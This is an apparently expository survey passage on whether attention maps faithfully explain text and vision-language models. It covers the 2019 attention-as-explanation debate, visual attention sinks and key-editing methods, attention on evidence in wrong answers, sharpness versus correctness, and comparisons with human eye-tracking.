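Before VLMs became common, researchers who work on text were already debating whether attention weights explain a model's reasoning. Many papers presented them as if they did. In 2019, Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied models that read a text with a recurrent network, which passes information from word to word, and then apply a single layer of attention to the network's outputs.

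They argued that if attention explains a prediction, the words with large weights should also matter by other measures. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the average agreement with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their datasets. It was much higher, mostly between 0.5 and 0.8, in simpler models that processed each word separately. This fits the idea that attention differs from influence because models mix information between words.

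They also argued that different weights should lead to a different prediction. For each text, they searched for weights as unlike the original ones as possible that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and they often found them. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". An alternative set highlighted "was" instead, and the model still scored the review at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words identify these patients, and moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

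Serrano and Smith deleted attended items from text classifiers. Removing the item with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither deletion changed the model's decision. They then removed items one after another until the decision flipped, ordering them either by gradient or by attention. In every model whose encoder combined information across words, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

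Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the search for alternative weights. The search picks weights freely, although a trained part of the model computes them. It also has too much freedom, because it can adjust several weights to match a single output. In the worked example, weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 would give an output of 0.104, almost the same as the original 0.108. Such alternatives are easy to find with three weights, and even easier for a film review, which has well over a hundred words, each with its own weight.

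They therefore trained complete models to make the same predictions as the originals with different attention. This worked on several datasets, although the attention could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. They then gave each set of weights to a simple model that processes words one at a time. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights, so the original weights evidently held some information about which words mattered. On records of anaemia, however, the alternatives did as well as the originals. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention for question answering and inference tasks, so attention may be harder to manipulate on those tasks.

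Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models needed attention at all. On two news datasets, models with equal weights on every word did almost as well as models with learned weights (0.960 against 0.964 on one). They dropped these datasets from the rest of their analysis, arguing that attention can't explain a prediction that doesn't depend on it.

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful one and thought a heatmap is misleading if a very different heatmap fits the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", and that a merely plausible account can be useful even if others exist. But Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that their own results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

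Someone who wants to know what caused an answer needs a faithful explanation. But the existence of alternative weights is weak evidence about causes. In the worked example, the alternative weights leave the output almost unchanged, yet B and C both matter a great deal. Serrano and Smith's deletions come closer to testing causal use, although the deleted vectors already contain information from other words.

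### From text to images

The argument about mixing is at least as strong for VLMs. In the text models, attention came closest to matching influence when each word stayed separate, whereas a VLM's encoder mixes patches and dozens of later layers then mix tokens. Redundancy is also a problem, since neighbouring patches often show parts of the same object. A VLM also may not need attention to the image to answer. LLaVA-Med-7B answered Yes to every question about an X-ray, and an attention map could explain little about such answers.

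The numbers from 2019 don't apply to VLMs, because the models tested then mostly had one or two attention layers and chose among a few classes, while a VLM has many heads in every layer and picks each token from a large vocabulary. Serrano and Smith cautioned that multi-headed attention might behave differently.

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) applies the case against attention weights to models that combine images and text. These models add a problem that text models didn't have, because an answer may depend on an image region and a phrase in the question together. A map of the image alone does not measure how much each contributed. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between how concentrated a model's attention was and whether its answer was correct. Yet masking the top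 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points.

Attention can also be a good guide to influence in a model built for that purpose. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a VLM with a visual grounder, a component trained to pick out relevant image regions. The model scored 83.8% on V\* Bench, a test of finding small details in large images. Masking the regions that the grounder attended to most lowered the score by 47.3 points, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it by 6.1. This masking test is strong evidence that the model relied on the regions the grounder attended to most.

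## Attention sinks in vision-language models

The brightest patches on an attention map often have nothing to do with the question. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, mapped LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention for single words such as "knife" and "cup". The same few unrelated patches received high attention whichever word they chose. These patches are called visual attention sinks. In some models they contribute almost nothing to the answer, but in others they seem to carry information that the model uses.

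### How researchers found sinks

Attention sinks were first found in language models. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues found that a few tokens, usually those at the start, drew much of the attention whatever their content. Such a token is a text-sink. Su and colleagues, who reviewed more than 200 studies of sinks, report that in LLaMA and other widely used language models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of attention heads. Punctuation and line breaks can also become sinks.

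In the same year, Darcet and colleagues described something similar in vision transformers, the image networks that most VLMs use as encoders. A few background patches had unusually long vectors and drew far more attention than their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues then added extra tokens, called registers, that did not represent any patch. The registers took over the patches' role as sinks, and the attention maps picked out objects better. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that registers can become sinks, so they may move the surplus attention without removing it.

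The softmax helps explain why sinks form, because it makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. If a head reads from 1,000 tokens with equal scores, it copies the average of 1,000 value vectors, which may only add noise. If one token's scaled score is 10 higher than the rest, that token gets about 96% of the weight, because e to the power of 10 is about 22,000. If its value vector is also close to zero, the token acts as a sink, and the head copies almost nothing when it has nothing useful to add. The first token suits this role because every later token can normally read from it.

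Fan and colleagues found signs of attention sinks in the early layers of VLMs, where the most attended patches stayed the same regardless of the question. Blocking the top tenth of these patches in layers 1 and 2 hardly changed the scores of four models. Blocking every image token in layer 1 lowered the average score of two LLaVA models from 72.6 to 65.2. Blocking them in layers 2 to 7 lowered it only to 72.1, since the system prompt (the fixed instructions ahead of the image) could absorb the attention instead. Only layer 1 seems to need image tokens for this.

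Highly attended image tokens matter more in the middle layers. When Fan and colleagues blocked the most attended 10% of image tokens in layers 9 to 15 of LLaVA-v1.5 7B, the model's GQA score fell from 61.95 to 54.09. Blocking the least attended 10% left the score at 61.93. *SAGE* (2026) describes a matching pattern in the attention maps, which concentrate on the same regions whatever the prompt in the early and final layers but change with the prompt in the middle layers.

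### Massive activations and spare attention

Kang and colleagues wanted a way to tell sinks from relevant patches without looking at the picture. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the marker that opens the text is a text-sink, and its vector has extremely large values, called massive activations, at positions 1415 and 2533. They found massive activations at the same positions in the unrelated bright patches, but not in the relevant ones.

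Their detector divides the larger absolute value of the two by the root mean square of the whole vector, which measures the typical size of its entries. A token counts as a sink if the result is 20 or more. The positions of the two values in the vector vary between models, but each VLM shares them with its underlying language model. Kang and colleagues therefore suspect that VLMs inherit their sinks from the language model.

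The sinks lie mostly on the background, but the background also makes up most of an ordinary photograph. In one set of labelled photographs, 90.5% of sink tokens fell on the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. In another set, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

Kang and colleagues tested whether the model needed the sinks by using attention knockout to stop text tokens from attending to them. The model's score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, barely changed. Blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they drew new random tokens in every layer, so the random knockout could affect many more patches across the network. But they also multiplied attention weights by transformed value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues had proposed, and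 found that sinks contributed much less than other image tokens.

If a model doesn't need the attention it gives to sinks, moving that attention to the rest of the image might improve its performance. Kang and colleagues' method, Visual Attention Redistribution, first selects heads that attend to the image and put most of that attention on non-sink tokens. In these heads, it takes 60% of the attention on all sinks, in both the text and the image, and distributes it among the non-sink image tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

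All six models tested improved without retraining. LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA and from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about photographs. The share of its captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 45.0% to 43.2%. Gains were often smaller in newer models. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, rose from 64.5 to 64.7 on GQA. The choice of heads was crucial. When the method changed every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce answers and scored zero on all three tests.

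### Sinks that borrow attention from the text

In their study of "borrowed" sinks, Zhang and colleagues asked what makes an image token become a sink. They examined ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families. Most of their measurements use V\*, whose questions about small details come with a target box around the queried object. The box covers less than half a percent of the image tokens.

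They define a sink as an image token outside the target box that gets at least 100 times its uniform share of the image attention. Qwen3-VL represents a V\* image with about 3,300 tokens, so a uniform share is 0.03% and a sink must get at least 3%. They exclude tokens inside the box so that strong attention to the queried object doesn't count as a sink.

By this measure, seven of the ten models had substantial sinks. In the layer where sinks were strongest, one to five tokens received 24% to 81% of the attention on the image. In the other three models, the share was at most 12%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the question with a generic prompt, most of the sinks stayed where they were.

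The language model seems to determine whether strong sinks appear. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models, and sinks received 2% of the image attention in the first and 24% in the second. Size matters too, since the smallest Qwen3-VL model had much weaker sinks than the larger ones.

#### The key that makes a sink

An attention head sets its weights by comparing queries with keys, so Zhang and colleagues examined the sinks' keys. They subtracted the average image key from each image token's key and from the text-sink's key, then measured the cosine similarity between the two results. This centred cosine similarity is 1 when the centred keys point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Sinks typically scored 0.95 to 1.00 in the four models that have strong sinks and let every layer read the whole prompt, and 0.56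 to 0.87 in Gemma-4. Other image tokens scored near 0.

The measure separated sinks from other tokens almost perfectly in all seven models. Zhang and colleagues used the size of a token's internal vector to represent the massive-activation approach. It distinguished sinks in the Qwen3-based models and Pixtral, but not reliably in Gemma-4. Massive activations may therefore be only one way for a token to become a sink.

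Zhang and colleagues edited keys on 20 images to test whether the key causes the attention, which matching directions alone wouldn't show. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the text-sink's direction from the sinks' keys cut the sinks' share of image attention from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. When they gave eight random image tokens a copy of the text-sink's key, those tokens took 91% to 97% of the image attention across the four models. An ordinary patch can therefore become the brightest on the attention map without any change to the content it passes on.

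#### Removing the sinks

The full key edit applies this in every layer to image tokens whose centred cosine is above 0.5. For each such token, it changes the key k as follows:

k ← k − (k·û − m)û

Here û is the text-sink key's direction, k·û is how far the token's key extends along it, and m is the median of k·û over all image tokens. The edit makes a sink's key typical of image tokens in this one direction and leaves its value vector unchanged. If more than 2% of the image tokens in a layer pass the threshold, the edit skips that layer.

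The table below gives results for the four models that have strong sinks and no limit on how far back they can attend. Columns with arrows show figures before and after the edit.

| Model | Image attention on sinks at their peak | Question's attention on the text-sink | Images where the most attended image token is in the target box | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 57% → 67% | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% |
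| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% | 54% → 68% | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 44% → 65% | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 40% → 51% | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% |

The attention that the sinks lost went back to the text-sink, which is why Zhang and colleagues call that attention borrowed. The target gained no attention. It was more often the most attended part of the image only because the sinks no longer outranked it.

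Accuracy changed by at most three points, and the edited models gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99% of questions. The edits had little effect because the sinks' value vectors were small and pointed in much the same direction as the text sink's, so they added little that the text sink didn't already supply. In the layer where sinks peaked, they held 29% to 77% of the image attention but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output, measured by vector length.

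The edit can hurt performance. Qwen3-VL-2B, which has only weak sinks, lost seven points on V\* because the edit created a new sink in an early layer. Limiting the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers removed most of the loss.

Zhang and colleagues also tried deleting the brightest patches from the finished heatmap, but brightness alone can't distinguish a sink from the evidence. In Qwen3-VL-8B, after they deleted every token above 100 times the uniform share, the brightest remaining token was in the target box on 20% of images, compared with 45% for the key edit in the same layers. In InternVL3-8B, 85% of the tokens above that threshold were inside the target box, so deleting them mostly removed the right answer from the map.

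### Using the cleaned map to look again

Zhang and colleagues used the cleaned map to show models part of the image a second time, in close-up. When a model has generated at least 32 tokens of reasoning and its next-token prediction becomes uncertain, the software crops the most attended window from the original image. The window is a third as wide and a third as high as the image, plus a small margin. The software inserts the crop into the reasoning, and the model continues from there.

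This "re-look" improved accuracy in 39 of 40 model-benchmark combinations, with an average gain of 4.3 points across all 40. That average includes 12 combinations with Gemma-4, which used crops from uncleaned maps. In the other 28, crops from cleaned maps improved accuracy by an average of 4.1 points, compared with 2.9 for crops from uncleaned maps. The difference came from models with sinks.

On V\*, when the software inserted a crop, it missed the target 78% of the time using Qwen3-VL-8B's raw map and 10% of the time using the cleaned map. The raw crops still raised accuracy by 2.1 points, compared with 3.7 for the cleaned crops, a difference of about three questions out of 191. On the larger HR-Bench 4K set, accuracy rose by 0.8 points with raw crops and 4.1 with cleaned crops, which is stronger evidence that cleaning helped.

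Some of the benefit may come from pausing to process another image, whatever it shows. In six of the ten models, the software inserted a crop on more than 90% of questions, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare this with inserting one every time or at a random moment. The crop also gives the model new information by restoring detail lost when the software shrinks a large image. The gains show that the cleaned map can help to find evidence for a revised answer, but not that the model had used that evidence for its original answer.

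### Does moving attention to the image help?

Zhang and colleagues also tested redistribution, and their result seems to contradict Kang and colleagues' gains. They spread the sinks' attention over the other image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Attention on the target rose by up to 2.6 times in the first model and doubled or tripled in the second. Accuracy stayed flat in both, whether they changed every head or only heads with more than half their attention on the image.

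The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Kang and colleagues also took attention from text-sinks, which hold far more of it than visual sinks do. They redistributed attention both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues did so only while the model read the prompt. The models and questions differed as well. V\* has only 191 questions, so a one-point gain would be about two more correct answers. Many of the gains Kang and colleagues found in newer models were smaller than one point.

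Kan et al. (2026), in *RAR*, report substantial gains on 20 benchmarks from a method that refocuses attention on relevant regions. The method also reduces the number of sink heads and adds a shared head to preserve information about the whole image, so we can't tell from the gains whether extra attention to the image is enough. The safest conclusion is that redistributing attention can help some models on some tasks. But a better answer after the change doesn't mean that the original attention map showed what the model had used.

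### Sinks that carry information

Gemma-4 is the clearest exception to the idea that sinks are empty. Most of its layers use a sliding window, so a token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. When the image is large, the text-sink falls outside the question's window, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted inside the window. The image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and much of the difference went to the text before the image. Shrinking the image also removed detail, so the test did not isolate the effect of the window.

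Unlike the sinks in the other families, Gemma-4's sinks have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the attention output of their layers. The key edit changed between 4% and 22% of Gemma-4's answers on V\*, depending on model size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Gemma-4 uses its sinks. It is still unclear whether the vectors describe the image or provide a fairly constant signal that later layers have come to rely on.

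*When Sinks Help or Hurt* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sinks that arise in the vision encoder from those that form in the language model. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studied the encoder's sinks in LLaVA-7B and found three to five tokens per image with unusually long vectors. Each got 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token. These sinks also had massive activations, but at different positions from those of the language model's sinks.

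Luo and colleagues argue that the encoder's sinks summarise the image. They isolated image tokens and had the language model turn each one into words. On 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the sinks produced words for the main subject far more often than other tokens did. They then gave the model either only the sinks or only the other tokens, on 600 questions. With only the sinks, the model did well on simple images and questions about the whole scene. On detailed images with questions about a small part, it did better without the sinks.

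This complicates Kang and colleagues' results, because their detector checks only the positions associated with the language model's sinks. Their method may therefore treat the encoder's sinks as ordinary image tokens and give them extra attention. Some of the gains could then come from the extra attention to summaries of the image, although nobody in these studies tested that.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) disputes the link between the two kinds of sink. It reports that the language model largely ignores the encoder's sinks. The language model's own visual sinks were nearly identical across images even before the first layer (similarity above 0.95), so they could hold little information about any particular image.

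The disagreement may be partly about definitions. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold for a sink at 100 times the uniform share of image attention, which is about 17% for LLaVA-7B's 576 image tokens. The encoder's sinks in Luo and colleagues' study each receive only about 1%. Both findings could therefore hold, with strong sinks depending on the language model and weaker, more informative ones coming from the encoder.

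### What a bright patch can mean

A bright patch in an attention map may mark the evidence, as it often does in the middle layers. It may also be a place where heads put excess attention, a substitute for a text sink they can't attend to, or a token that holds a summary of the whole image. In the last case, the patch could affect the answer even though the part of the image beneath it is irrelevant. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* notes that researchers have lacked a practical way to distinguish the computations behind similar-looking sinks.

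If a bright patch in an attention heatmap stays bright when the model is asked unrelated questions, it is probably a sink. Measuring the patch's value vector can then show how much content the head copies from it, and an intervention can show whether the answer depends on it. A finished heatmap alone is not enough for any of these checks.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments support the claim that the edit removes a known source of error from four of the models and makes the map better at locating the queried object. This is narrower than their claim that the cleaned map is "again a record of where the model looks". The experiments are also strong evidence against the raw map as an explanation, since the bright spots moved while the answers barely changed.

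The cleaned map may not show what the model uses to decide. Zhang and colleagues did not remove the image content under its bright areas to see whether the original answer changed. The map still leaves out value vectors and later processing, and it keeps some artefacts. In the late layers of every model tested, the most attended token after the edit still fell on the outer edge of the image several times more often than expected by chance.

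## Observational studies of where model attention lands

Sinks account for some of the brightest patches on an attention map, but other bright patches fall on the part of the image that contains the answer. Several groups have studied where attention lands without changing anything inside the model. They compare the attention map with boxes people drew around the evidence, with whether the model's answers are correct, and with where people look in the same images.

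### Attention on the evidence when the answer is wrong

A VLM that answers wrongly may have missed the relevant part of the image, or it may have found that part and failed to use it. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these failures in six models, two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. Their questions came from VisualCoT, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around the evidence for each answer. All the questions in the study involve reading something in a photograph, scanned document, receipt or infographic.

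In Liu and colleagues' study, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image. Deeper layers concentrated on a few patches and gave more attention to tokens inside the box around the evidence than to tokens outside it. This was also true when the answer was wrong. In one such case the model refused to answer although the evidence was clearly visible, and in another it made something up. Liu and colleagues call this pattern "seeing but not believing" and conclude that the models had perceived the right evidence.

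Some layers locate the evidence much better than others. Liu and colleagues scored each layer by AUROC, the chance that a random patch inside the box around the evidence gets more attention than a random patch outside it. Guessing would score 50%. They used 100 questions about text in photographs and kept the best tenth of the layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the best layers (14, 15, 17 and 19 of 32) averaged 92%, compared with 84% for all layers. In the smaller Gemma 3 model, the best four averaged 80%, compared with 65%. The best layers were near the middle in LLaVA, close to the output in Qwen and scattered at intervals in Gemma, so using the same layers for every model will produce poor maps for some of them.

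Maps from the selected layers scored between 79% and 85% on all four kinds of question combined, depending on the model. That is well above chance, but the maps are still imprecise. If 20 of an image's 500 patches held the evidence, a score of 85% would mean that about 72 irrelevant patches ranked above the average evidence patch.

The result for wrong answers is also an average over many questions, so attention could have been on the evidence in nearly all the wrong answers, or strongly on it in half of them and elsewhere in the rest. Still, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Magnifying What Matters*, found the same pattern in four other models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, that were given long texts as images of pages. In two closely related models, attention to the evidence was slightly lower for wrong answers than for right ones, but it remained well above attention to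 the rest of the page.

### Highlighting the attended region

If a model finds the evidence and then neglects it, pointing the evidence out might help. Liu and colleagues therefore used attention from the selected layers to edit the image. They first looked for any patch more than ten times as bright as each of its neighbours and replaced its score with the neighbours' average. They suspected that such patches merely resemble the evidence in texture or edges, but isolated bright spots are also typical of sinks, so this step may work partly by removing sinks. They then blurred the map and used it to darken the image:

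new pixel = (0.5 + 0.5e) × old pixel

Here e is the attention score at that point, from 0 to 1. The most attended areas keep their brightness and the least attended lose half of theirs. The model then answers the question again from the edited image.

The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose in all eight models they tested, by 5.7 percentage points on average.

| Model that answered | Model that supplied the attention map | Exact matches, original image | Exact matches, highlighted image |
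|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.5% | 49.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 49.4% | 54.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 79.3% | 83.2% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Itself | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Itself | 69.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Itself | 56.6% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Itself | 69.3% | 75.3% |

Half of the models used another model's attention map, because extracting their own attention took too much memory. LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which had the largest gain, was one of them, so its result can't show that it had found the evidence by itself. Most of its gain came from text in photographs, where its score rose from 48.4% to 75.3%, while on receipts it rose only from 41.4% to 43.9%. The relevant results for "seeing but not believing" are those of the four models that used their own maps, where the average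 gain was 5.5 points.

The highlighted image also came with a new instruction to use only words from the picture, "especially those in the highlighted region". That instruction could raise the number of exact matches on reading questions even without highlighting. Liu and colleagues tested an instruction to focus on the relevant evidence in the original image, and it changed the scores by less than one point. But that instruction didn't restrict the model to words in the picture, so this test doesn't show how much the new wording contributed.

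The location of the highlight probably matters. An alternative method that masks the image according to final-layer attention located the evidence less accurately and raised exact matches by only 2.2 points on average. A cleaner comparison would have used the same prompt with a highlight of the same shape in a random place.

### Finding text and reading it

Even if the highlighting works as intended, attention on a region doesn't show that the model correctly perceived what was there. For example, if a model is asked for the total on a receipt, an attention head could find the right line because the word "Total" is next to it, while the image tokens for the digits are too coarse to distinguish 18.50 from 13.50. The attention map would peak inside the box, but the answer would be wrong because the model misread the digits, not because it read them correctly and failed to use them. LLaVA-1.5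 represents a whole page with 576 image tokens, so it may well attend to small print that it can't read.

The eye-tracking studies of radiologists classified these cases as recognition errors and decision errors. Liu and colleagues' phrase describes a decision error, but their attention measurements would look the same for either type.

The highlighting results support their interpretation better than the maps do. Darkening the area around the evidence adds no detail to it, so a model that then answers correctly could evidently read the text at the original resolution. But this applies to a minority of errors. Qwen2.5-VL 7B initially got 26.6% of the answers wrong, and its net gain of 5 points is less than a fifth of that.

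Zeng and colleagues instead enlarged the evidence. For 1,000 questions about pages of text, they redrew the sentences that held the answer at 1.5 times the original font size, so each letter covered more than twice the area. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.9%. The model went from wrong to right on 21.9% of all questions, about a third of those it had originally missed, and from right to wrong on 5.5% of all questions.

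Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had located the evidence but needed help to use it. A simpler explanation for some of the corrected answers is that the model couldn't read the text until it was enlarged. Large type also stands out from the rest of the page, as a highlight does, so the experiment can't separate the effect of legibility from that of emphasis.

A more direct way to test what a model has perceived is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a fact from the model's internal vectors. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used probes while training Qwen2.5-VL-3B to play simple games. In a card game, a probe could read the card values from the vision encoder's output with 98% to 100% accuracy throughout training. The model itself became better at naming the cards as training went on, so the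 information was available before the model made full use of it, much as Liu and colleagues suggest. However, a probe can also recover information that the model never uses. Attention changed very little, with the average image token's attention rising from 0.340 to 0.358 times the average for all tokens.

### Sharp attention and correct answers

People often trust a heatmap more when it has a single small bright spot. Mann and colleagues tested whether concentrated attention correlates with correct answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes largely the same experiments on the same three models, so the two papers count as one body of evidence.

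For each layer, they averaged attention over the heads and the answer tokens and scaled it so that the image patches added up to 1. They then measured sharpness in two ways. The first was spatial entropy:

H = −Σ mₛ log mₛ

Here mₛ is the share of image attention on patch s, and the sum runs over all patches. With natural logarithms, H is 0 if one patch has all the attention, 1.4 if four patches share it equally and 6.4 if 576 patches do. The second measure, the component count, is the number of separate clusters formed by the patches that hold the top 30% of the attention, minus one, so a map with a single cluster scores 0.

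Neither measure correlated with correctness. On 3,090 questions about objects, counting, spatial relations and general reasoning, the correlation was −0.012 for entropy (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 for the component count (−0.034 to 0.036). These intervals rule out all but a very weak linear relationship.

One reason may be that sharp attention helps with some questions and isn't needed for others. In about 15% of the wrong answers examined from LLaVA-1.5, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. For example, the model could attend only to a chair and still say there was no chair. In about 22% of the correct answers, attention was scattered, usually because the question was about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy.

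These measures don't record where the attention is. A map focused on an empty corner gets the same entropy as one focused on the chair. The procedure also doesn't remove sinks, which LLaVA-1.5 is known to have, so low entropy could sometimes mean only that a sink was strong. The near-zero correlations are good evidence against trusting a heatmap just because it looks sharp, but they don't show that the location of attention is uninformative.

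#### Predicting errors from attention and from hidden states

Mann and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether LLaVA-1.5's answer was right from the model's attention on all 576 image patches in all 32 layers. The network's AUROC was 0.725 on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. Attention therefore holds some information about correctness, but extracting it took a trained network with 18,432 inputs, which a person looking at one averaged heatmap doesn't have.

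A probe of a single hidden state, the vector that a token holds after a given layer, did much better, with an AUROC of 0.956. The advantage varies by model, since the same kind of probe reached 0.971 for Qwen2-VL but only 0.738 for PaliGemma. Part of the advantage may also come from the yes-or-no questions, because a hidden state late in the network can reveal which answer the model is about to give. If most of the model's errors are false Yes answers, knowing the answer would by itself help predict them.

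Mann and colleagues also sampled ten answers to the same question with some randomness and recorded the share that agreed with the most common one. This measure of self-consistency had a correlation of 0.43 with correctness, and when all ten answers agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time. The method takes ten times as much computing as generating a single answer, but it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

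Some secondary figures differ between the two papers. For example, the probe's AUROC for PaliGemma on a set of open-ended questions is 0.834 in one and 0.738 in the other. The models are also small (3 to 7 billion parameters) and date from 2023 and 2024. Mann and colleagues acknowledge that attention may be more closely linked to correctness in larger models.

In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice visual puzzles, attention on the correct option correlated with answering correctly, at 0.34. When models were right, they attended much more to the correct option than to the others. When they were wrong, they attended about equally to the correct option and the one they chose. Even in the quarter of cases with the most attention on the correct option, accuracy was only 35.7%, compared with more than 80% for people. Location may matter more in these puzzles than in reading tasks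 because the options compete for attention. In a reading task, the model may find the right line nearly every time, so its answers differ only in whether it reads that line correctly.

### Why attention can be necessary but uninformative

Although the sharpness of attention didn't predict correctness, masking the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues conclude that the models need attention to extract visual features.

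A model can rely on what it sees in part of an image even when its attention to that part doesn't predict whether its answer is right. Suppose a model answers one question about each of 100 dog pictures, attends equally strongly to the dog in every picture, and gets 70 answers right. With the dogs hidden, it gets 60 right, so at least ten of its correct answers depended on seeing the dog. But its attention to the dog was just as strong in the 30 cases it got wrong, so the attention map can't be used to identify which answers to doubt.

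The difference between right and wrong answers must then arise elsewhere, such as in the content that attention retrieves or in later processing. Mann and colleagues traced how each model's preference for the correct answer over its closest rival changed from layer to layer. At the layer where image information had the most effect, feed-forward networks contributed 48% to 82% of the growth in that preference, depending on the model. Attention maps do not show this contribution.

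PaliGemma was asked whether a dog on a surfboard was wearing a collar, which was red and clearly visible. Its attention was in the sharpest 15% and had a single focus, on the dog. "Yes" gained support over the first ten layers but lost it by layer 14, and the model wrongly answered "No". LLaVA's attention formed three separate clusters on a picture of three baseball players, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92.

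The masking result supports the map less than it appears to, because Mann and colleagues report no comparison with masking a random 30% of patches. Masking that much of an image could lower accuracy whichever patches are chosen. The drops show that the models used something in the masked area, but not that the most attended patches mattered more than others.

### Matching human gaze

Some researchers compare model attention with human eye movements on the same images. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tracked the eyes of 49 people as they viewed 200 photographs that each contained at least one person. Twenty-two viewers described the whole scene (the Describe task). The other 27 picked someone in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to (the Social task).

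The researchers trained four small captioning models for the same two tasks, pairing each of two vision encoders with each of two decoders, which write the captions. One encoder was a vision transformer (ViT) and the other was a convolutional network (CNN), which builds up its representation of an image from small neighbouring areas. One decoder was a transformer and the other was an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. All four models trained on the same data, so differences in their attention should mostly come from their design, although the decoders also differed in size.

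To compare two maps, Christian and colleagues ranked the points in each from least to most attended and correlated the ranks. The average correlation between two viewers was low, at 0.27 in the Social task and 0.25 in the Describe task. The table gives each map's score as a percentage of that human agreement, so a score of 89% in the Describe task is a correlation of only 0.22. The two right-hand columns give the score after correcting for people's general tendency to look at the centre.

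| Map | Describe | Social | Describe, corrected for centre | Social, corrected for centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89% | 89% | 54% | 68% |
| ViT and LSTM | 83% | 81% | 63% | 66% |
| CNN and transformer | 61% | 74% | 48% | 54% |
| ViT and transformer | 48% | 57% | 36% | 52% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 94% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66% | 76% | 32% | 54% |
| Average gaze on the other photographs | 94% | 74% | −3% | −2% |
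| Outlines of the people in the photograph | 80% | 98% | 72% | 92% |

The LSTM models matched human gaze best, but their attention changed least between tasks. Christian and colleagues correlated the maps for the two tasks on each photograph, so a lower correlation means a larger change. The correlation was 0.66 for people, 0.75 and 0.77 for the LSTM models, and about 0.35 for the transformer models. If a model looked where people look for the same reasons, its attention should shift when the task gives people a reason to look elsewhere.

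The LSTM maps were also nearly uniform. People concentrated their gaze on the equivalent of about 18 to 26 of the 196 patches, whereas the LSTM models spread their attention over about 195. The maps could still score well because rank correlation depends only on the order of the patches' values, not on how much they differ. Such a map could also look convincingly like a human one if its contrast were stretched for display.

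#### Shared biases

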